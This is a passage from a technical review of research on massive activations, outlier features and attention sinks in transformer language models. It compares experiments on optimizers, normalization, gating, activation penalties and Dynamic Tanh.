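| GPT-2 | Both | 10 | 7 | 318 | 22.8 |
| Llama2 | Neither | 435 | 170 | 4,623 | 17.4 |
| Llama2 | Softmax-1 | 208 | 181 | 1,340 | 17.2 |
| Llama2 | OrthoAdam | 436 | 170 | 4,686 | 17.4 |
| Llama2 | Both | 4 | 7 | 161 | 17.3 |

The two changes together also worked in a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. First-token kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

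### How much of this is Adam's doing

Kaul and colleagues claim that Adam is the main cause of the outliers, and this holds fairly well for outlier features in GPT-2. OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis of ordinary tokens from 142 to 20, while softmax-1 alone left it unchanged.

The Adam explanation does not hold for massive activations. With OrthoAdam alone, the first token's largest activation was still 4,285. Softmax-1, which changes only attention, reduced that activation much more, but it remained massive. In the Llama2 model, OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect on the first token or the others, but adding it to softmax-1 removed nearly all the excess kurtosis. The outliers in that model persisted unless both ordinary softmax and ordinary Adam were replaced.

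The comparison with SGD has a similar limitation. In a shorter series of GPT-2 runs, all using softmax-1, kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (a related optimizer that also scales each parameter separately), and between 3 and 5 with SGD. Kaul and colleagues did not try SGD with ordinary softmax, and when they put ordinary softmax back into an OrthoAdam model, kurtosis rose from 3 to 323. Caples and Neuhaus's experiment supports the view that Adam contributes to extreme activations, but their model was tiny, and they did not report the first token separately.

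Normalization gains also affect outliers. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, a single shared gain gave a kurtosis of 3, while a separate gain for each dimension, as in LLaMA models, gave 381. Adam with separate gains and softmax-1 gave a lower kurtosis, 230. Separate gains break the rotational symmetry that the argument against Adam relies on, so they can favor particular dimensions under any optimizer. Neither Adam nor separate gains are necessary for outliers in general, since Elhage and colleagues' model had outliers with a shared gain under Adam, and the models here had them with separate gains under OrthoAdam.

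Other evidence also suggests that the optimizer is not the only cause. The survey by Su and colleagues describes a training recipe that replaces Adam with Muon, an optimizer that does not favor individual dimensions, but the recipe needed further changes to eliminate outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports much smaller activations in models that kept Adam but changed the architecture.

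A hidden state with low kurtosis can still be large. In Kaul and colleagues' 350-million-parameter GPT-2 with both changes, first-token kurtosis was 3.1 and the largest activation averaged 388. If the values were roughly normal, the largest of 1,024 would be about three and a half standard deviations from zero, so typical entries would have had magnitudes around 100. None of these entries is a massive activation, because none stands out from the median, but part of the difference was in how the size was distributed across the dimensions.

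### How a feed-forward block produces the spike

Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced the large values in LLaMA2-7B to the feed-forward block of the second layer. Like most recent models, LLaMA2 uses a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies the normalized state *h* by two matrices, applies a function called SiLU to one result, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A final matrix combines these products into the output through weighted sums. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero. Where SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, both factors in each product are linear in *h*, so doubling *h* would quadruple the output.

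For the few dimensions that become massive, one direction *s* dominates this quadratic function. The output is then approximately

λ · (*s* · *h*)² = λ · *d* · cos²θ

where λ is the amplification along *s*, *d* is the number of dimensions, and θ is the angle between *s* and *h*. (The paper's final formula omits the squares, although they follow from the step before it.) With 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.9 gives *d* · cos²θ = 3,318. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64, which gives 1. Tokens close to *s* therefore get an output thousands of times larger than most others. The affected dimensions share nearly the same *s*, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios.

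The first token reaches *s* easily because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always 1, so an attention block applies the same linear transformation to whatever token comes first. Training can shape that transformation to turn almost any first token toward *s*. The rare exceptions are mostly characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings have hardly moved from their initial values. Periods and line breaks reach *s* in a similar way. Normalization enlarges them in the early layers, and many heads at those positions then attend mainly to the token itself, much as they do at the first token.

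The large value then persists in the residual stream because the blocks that follow add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Blocks 4 and 62 are both feed-forward blocks. Block 4 creates the spike, and block 62 cancels it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

This explanation fits LLaMA2-7B better than some other models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and found that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged only in LLaMA2-7B. The cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.97 in that model but 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper proposes that one dimension of the feed-forward block's input triggers massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, that dimension had a value of 8.8 for the first token, while every other entry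 was below 2.

When Mao and colleagues forced the trigger to a strongly negative value, the massive activations disappeared, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. But setting the trigger to zero left the sink intact, which suggests that other dimensions contribute. Their account retains the quadratic growth but proposes a different trigger for it. It does not explain why training makes one dimension the trigger.

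Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also find that massive activations arise in one layer, but they attribute more of the effect to the normalization before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's state is concentrated in dimensions where the normalization has large gains, so normalization enlarges it more than other tokens' states. The feed-forward block then amplifies it much further. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues' experiments, in which separate gains had a strong effect.

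The amplifier seems to be an efficient way to make massive activations rather than the reason for them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks in a model with attention blocks and trained it. Its largest activation still built up to 637 over many layers, and 73.9 percent of its heads had a sink.

### Moving the normalization

That model belongs to a series of LLaMA-style models with seven billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens by default. The table shows changes to normalization and training. The sink ratio here is the share of heads in which any token in the first half of a 64-token sequence receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

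| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
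| Adam's β₂ at 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| Adam's β₂ at 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Normalizing a block's output before adding it to the residual stream limits how much the block can add. With this change, the largest activation fell by 86 percent and perplexity improved, while the sink ratio barely changed. The query-key variant normalizes the queries and keys instead of the block's whole input. In that variant, the largest activation fell below 100, so the model had sinks but no massive activations by the usual definition.

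This is strong evidence that pre-norm makes the extreme values possible and that sinks don't require them, but it doesn't show that the values are useless in a pre-norm model. Shangwen Sun and colleagues themselves argue that such a model uses them as hidden constants, which help it separate the sink's key from other keys.

The experiments on context length produced the opposite result, massive activations with few sinks. When the researchers computed the training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096, so that the model never had to predict a token from a short context, the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470 and the sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent. They conclude that sinks mainly help a head concentrate on nearby text, because attention given to the sink does not go to distant tokens.

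The massive activations in these models are clear, but the fall in sinks is harder to interpret. The sink ratio comes from 64-token sequences, and these models were not directly trained to predict at such early positions. Their heads might use sinks more at the positions included in the training loss. The fall is also hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' finding that longer training texts produce more sinks. In Shangwen Sun and colleagues' models, increasing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens while keeping short contexts in the loss raised the sink ratio only from 42.1 to 46.0 percent.

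### What sets the size

Adam's settings clearly affect massive activations, but not in a way that makes Adam their only cause. Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 10 steps when β₂ is 0.9, 20 when it is 0.95 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The largest activation was highest at 0.95. At 0.999 it fell by half, but the sink ratio and perplexity also got worse. Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation but gave the model fewer sinks, so past some point larger activations evidently don't increase sinks.

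*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains the effect of weight decay as a balance. The loss gradient pushes the weights that write to a large dimension to grow, and weight decay shrinks them by a fixed fraction. In the Pythia models, the decay coefficient was 0.01, while the raw gradient's push was only about 0.0001 in the same units, far too weak to maintain the large dimensions. But Adam divides a gradient by its typical size, so a weak, steady gradient can produce a large update. After this rescaling, the push exceeded 0.01 for the large dimensions and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. In these models, Adam helps sustain massive activations as well as outlier features.

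In their own 51-million-parameter models, McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of a massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. With no decay, the activation never peaked during the run. The dimensions that carry the large values seem to be determined by chance. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds, had none of their top three dimensions in common.

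None of this explains why training enlarges these weights. Chen and Yao propose that a large hidden state limits the gradient that reaches the sink token, and their measurements fit this. Gradients on keys and values, but not on queries, spiked at the first token, as expected if the excess comes from later tokens attending to it. RMSNorm scaled the gradient by a factor almost exactly inversely proportional to the hidden state's size, and beyond the first layer the total gradient changed little across each attention block.

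In Chen and Yao's explanation, the sink comes first and the massive activation is a response to it, which reverses the usual order. The explanation predicts only a minimum size for the activation, though weight decay could set the upper limit. Chen and Yao don't claim to explain how sinks and massive activations are first learned.

Their argument also concerns the size of the whole hidden state, not of any one entry. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest activation in a 51-million-parameter model, the token's root-mean-square size changed by only about 5 percent, and the gradient changed correspondingly. A hidden state of the same size spread evenly over all dimensions would shrink gradients just as much. The gradient account can therefore explain why a sink token's state grows, but not why the growth is concentrated in two or three dimensions. That needs another cause, such as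 Adam, separate normalization gains or the feed-forward amplifier.

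## What happens when models are trained without them

A model that cannot form extreme activations should perform worse if they serve a function it has no other way to perform, and no worse if they are only a by-product. Several groups have now tested this by training models with billions of parameters. The clearest results come from models that were given a substitute for these activations.

### Giving each head a gate

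Bondarenko and colleagues had reduced extreme values in small models with gates, which shrink a head's output directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates in a 15-billion-parameter model that uses about 2.5 billion parameters per token, training each version on 400 billion tokens. Their standard gate is

gated output = attention output × sigmoid(*xW*)

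where *x* is the current token's normalized hidden state and *W* is a learned matrix. The table compares this gate with weaker versions. The last column is the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One factor per channel | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One factor per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
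| Same factors for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Applied to value vectors instead | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Fixed, the same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Restricted to the range 0.5 to 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The per-channel gate nearly eliminated the sink, cut the largest activations by 91 percent and improved perplexity. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because the per-head gate adds only 1.6 million, and ungated models with up to 400 million more parameters had perplexities no lower than 5.953. The benefit was smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130.

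A gate that can't go below 0.5 can adjust a head but can't switch it off. Such a gate left the sink almost intact but still improved perplexity, so part of the benefit of gating doesn't come from removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part to the nonlinearity the gate adds between two matrices that would otherwise act as one. The better perplexity of gated models is therefore weak evidence that sinks are harmful.

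Another of their measurements supports the idea that gates and sinks serve the same function. The gated model's attention output had an average magnitude of 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The ungated model's attention output was already about that small.

Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model, doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without a gate, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with one. Qiu and colleagues tried to get the same stability by clipping each block's output at 300 or 100 before adding it to the residual stream, but neither limit worked. Large values in the stream are evidently not the only source of the instability.

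### Why the gate must depend on the input

Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the information available to the gate in their seven-billion-parameter models.

| What the gate depends on | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state, per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
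| Current hidden state, one factor per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Nothing (fixed), per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

A sink can turn a head on for one token and off for the next, because the attention it receives depends on the current token's query. A fixed gate can't do this, since it weakens the head by the same amount at every token. Only a gate computed separately for each head from the current hidden state has the same flexibility as a sink, and only that kind of gate made sinks rare. This suggests that a sink works as an input-dependent switch, and that a model stops using it when it has a better one.

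The failure of a fixed gate seems to conflict with the success of learned sinks, which are also constants. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, each head has one learned number *b* that enters the softmax as an extra score. *Heads of Security* (2026) says the head then discards the weight that goes to this score, so the remaining weights can sum to less than one.

A short proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) resolves this. Let *Z* be the sum of exp(*s*ᵢ) over the real tokens. The weight on token *i* becomes

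exp(*s*ᵢ) / (*Z* + exp(*b*)) = [exp(*s*ᵢ) / *Z*] × [*Z* / (*Z* + exp(*b*))]

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is a gate that changes with the input because *Z* does. Suppose *b* is 7 and a head attends over 100 tokens that all score 0. Then *Z* is 100, exp(*b*) is about 1,097, and the gate is 0.08, so the head is nearly off. If one token matches and its score rises to 10, *Z* becomes about 22,000 and the gate rises to 0.95, which switches the head on. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) likewise treats ordinary sinks, learned sinks and explicit gates as versions of one mechanism.

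At least in image models, some sinks do more than switch off attention heads. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of sink in DINOv2. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting those vectors to zero barely changed the model's final representations. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same information to every token. Adding gates removed the first kind but increased the second. It is less clear whether language models have many sinks of the second kind, though most of the sinks researchers have examined in them have small value vectors.

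### A substitute that acts only on gradients

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao propose that massive activations exist to limit the gradient that reaches a sink token. If so, a model with another way to limit that gradient shouldn't need them. Their V-scale change had this effect, but it also shrank the sink's value vector in the forward pass, which could also explain the result.

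Chen, Lin and Yao ran a control in a 0.3-billion-parameter model that applies V-scale's gradients during backpropagation but leaves the value vectors unchanged in the forward pass. Massive activations shrank about as much as with full V-scale, so smaller gradients alone were enough to weaken them. The model still formed strong sinks without massive activations.

At one billion parameters, the model with full V-scale performed about as well as the ordinary one on standard tests. It found one of several facts in a 2,048-token text with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 65.0 percent for the ordinary model. If massive activations help manage gradients, they help only during training, and a small change to backpropagation can mostly replace them.

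### The rescaling hypothesis

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, by many of the researchers behind the gating study, argues most strongly that models need extreme values. It says that because one large value shrinks every other entry under RMSNorm, a model can adjust that value to control how strongly the rest of a token's state reaches the next block. Softmax gives sinks a similar role, since a high score on one token shrinks the weights on all the others.

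The paper applies this mainly to outlier features, the dimensions that are large on most tokens. During normalization, the large value shrinks the other entries, and a small learned gain then almost removes the large value itself. If one entry accounts for a fraction *r* of the vector's length and its gain is close to zero, the size of the normalized output is at most proportional to √(1 − *r*²). This factor is 0.8 when *r* is 0.6, and 0.14 when *r* is 0.99. The gains in trained models are consistent with this mechanism. In one model, the gain for the main outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most others were near 1.

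Researchers trained versions of a two-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens to test whether training depends on extreme activations. In some versions, they clipped the residual stream, replacing any value beyond a limit with that limit.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipped at 100 | – | diverged |
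| Clipped at 10 | – | diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

Training failed at a limit of 100 without a gate, but a gated model trained at a limit of 10 with a loss increase of 0.003, which raises perplexity by about 0.3 percent. Gated models therefore need extreme values much less. The gated model's remaining peak of 2,800 came mainly from outlier features, which attention gates don't replace.

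To reduce the outlier features, the researchers put a second gate after each RMSNorm. It lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The loss might have fallen only because the gate made the model more flexible, but one variant helps separate the two effects. Its gate multiplies the whole vector by a single factor, so it can do little except rescale. This variant reduced the outlier features about as much but left the loss close to the baseline, which is good evidence that outlier features rescale the other entries.

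### Penalizing large values instead of clipping them

The clipping runs show that an ordinary model can't tolerate a hard limit of 100 under those training settings, but not that it needs values above 100. Clipping normally blocks the gradient through an entry that has hit the limit, so training can't directly correct that entry. Clipping also abruptly changes the direction of the hidden state. Either effect could disrupt training even if the large values had no function.

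Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, discouraged large values more gradually. They left the architecture alone and added a penalty to the training loss, the average over all activations *A* in the residual stream of

(|*A*| / 3)⁴

multiplied by 0.01. An activation of 3 contributes 1 to the average before this weighting, an activation of 30 contributes 10,000, and an activation of 3,000 contributes a trillion. In a 768-dimensional model reading 1,024 tokens, a single value of 3,000 in every layer would add about 13,000 to a loss that is otherwise around 3.

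In GPT-2 models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the penalty kept the largest activation at or below 20 throughout training. Perplexity was lower with the penalty than without it, at 18.68 versus 20.04 in the smallest model and 12.39 versus 13.84 in the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the ordinary models may have been weak baselines, as two of the intermediate sizes collapsed during training. The penalized models still trained well without a gate or a learned sink.

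This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary transformers need activations in the hundreds or thousands. It is weaker evidence against the rescaling hypothesis, because a model could rescale its states with values that the penalty allows. For example, if one entry of a 768-dimensional state is 20 and the rest are around 0.2, normalization makes the rest almost four times smaller than it would without the large entry. Liang and colleagues did not report whether their models had attention sinks.

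The researchers consider extreme values a mechanical artifact of the trained weights. Their main evidence is that a trained Qwen2.5 model produced values above 1,000 even when its input was random noise, while an untrained model given real text did not. But a functional mechanism stored in the weights could behave the same way. Almost any first token triggers massive activations, so their appearance on noise is weak evidence about whether they are useful.

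### The conflict over Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh, the entry-by-entry replacement for RMSNorm, offers a more direct test of rescaling. Its formula is

DyT(*x*) = γ · tanh(α*x*) + β

where α, β and γ are learned. One large entry can't shrink the others, so if rescaling through normalization is essential, models with Dynamic Tanh should be worse.

Two groups trained models without massive activations and got opposite results on performance. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found no harm to performance, with a perplexity of 10.0 compared with 10.1 for the ordinary model. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while the sink ratio rose to 61.0 percent. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports a loss of 2.216 compared with 1.964, or about 29 percent higher perplexity. The largest activation in that model was 73.

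| | Shangwen Sun and colleagues | *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 28 |
| Hidden-state dimensions | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Stated training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Learning rate, ordinary model | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

The learning rate is the most likely reason for the disagreement, though neither group tested this directly. In the two-billion-parameter experiments, the researchers tried four learning rates with Dynamic Tanh, and only the lowest, 0.0005, converged. They compared that run with an ordinary model trained at a rate more than eight times higher. Some of the gap may therefore come from the lower learning rate rather than from the loss of rescaling. An ordinary model trained at 0.0005 would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't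 report one.

The seven-billion-parameter models were all trained at a learning rate of 0.0003, apparently low enough for Dynamic Tanh to remain stable. A higher rate would have barely improved the ordinary model, whose perplexity was 10.1 at 0.0003, 10.0 at 0.0006 and 10.2 at 0.0012. On this interpretation, Dynamic Tanh harms performance only a little when the best learning rate is low, but a lot when an ordinary model can benefit from a high one.

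Other work supports the first part of this explanation. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) reports that in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, higher learning rates made activations under Dynamic Tanh grow sharply with depth and made training harder. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) finds that the stability of a related function depends on learning rate, batch size, depth and α. The starting value of α could also have contributed to the conflict. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) finds that in 64-million-parameter models, a low α helped when training data was scarce and hurt when there was more.

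The length of training is uncertain too. Shangwen Sun and colleagues state 100 billion tokens, but the 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens they list come to 10 billion. If the smaller figure is right, a disadvantage of Dynamic Tanh might not have had time to appear. Owen and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with Dynamic Tanh, which is closer to the finding of no disadvantage.

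In the two-billion-parameter experiments, gates narrowed the gap between the Dynamic Tanh and RMSNorm models. Gated attention brought the Dynamic Tanh model's loss to 2.041, and adding a gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer brought it to 1.969, close to the corresponding RMSNorm model's 1.951. The paper takes this as evidence that the ungated model did worse because it lacked rescaling. But the gated models also trained at a learning rate of 0.002, four times that of the ungated one, so the higher rate may explain some of the improvement.

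Rescaling through normalization therefore seems to make training at high learning rates easier, which is a function. But the seven-billion-parameter result is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that training requires this rescaling.

### Released models

The same pattern appears in four large open-weight models that *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* examined. Two of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, use ordinary softmax attention without a gate or a learned sink, and both have attention sinks and massive activations. In the Qwen model, the first token receives most of the attention and has activations above 1,000 in dimensions 1423 and 1806.

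The other two have a built-in substitute. GPT-OSS has learned sinks, and its real tokens show neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Qwen3-Next has gated attention. Its sinks are weaker than those of the other models, and its largest reported activation is 38.5. The four models differ in many other ways, including their training data, so this comparison proves little by itself. But it agrees with the controlled experiments, and it shows that developers can build large, capable models without massive activations.

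All four models still have outlier features. In Qwen3-Next, dimension 1572 is consistently larger than the others across tokens. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 holds a massive activation on the first token and is also large on most other tokens. Massive activations and outlier features can therefore share a dimension, although they did not in LLaMA2.

The rescaling hypothesis would predict this, because a gate or learned sink in the attention block doesn't change RMSNorm. The researchers therefore added their second gate, which follows RMSNorm, to a 24-billion-parameter model that already had gated attention, and trained it on 500 billion tokens. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 52.7 to 54.8. When they reduced weights and activations to 4 bits, the model with only gated attention scored 50.9, and the one with both gates scored 53.4.
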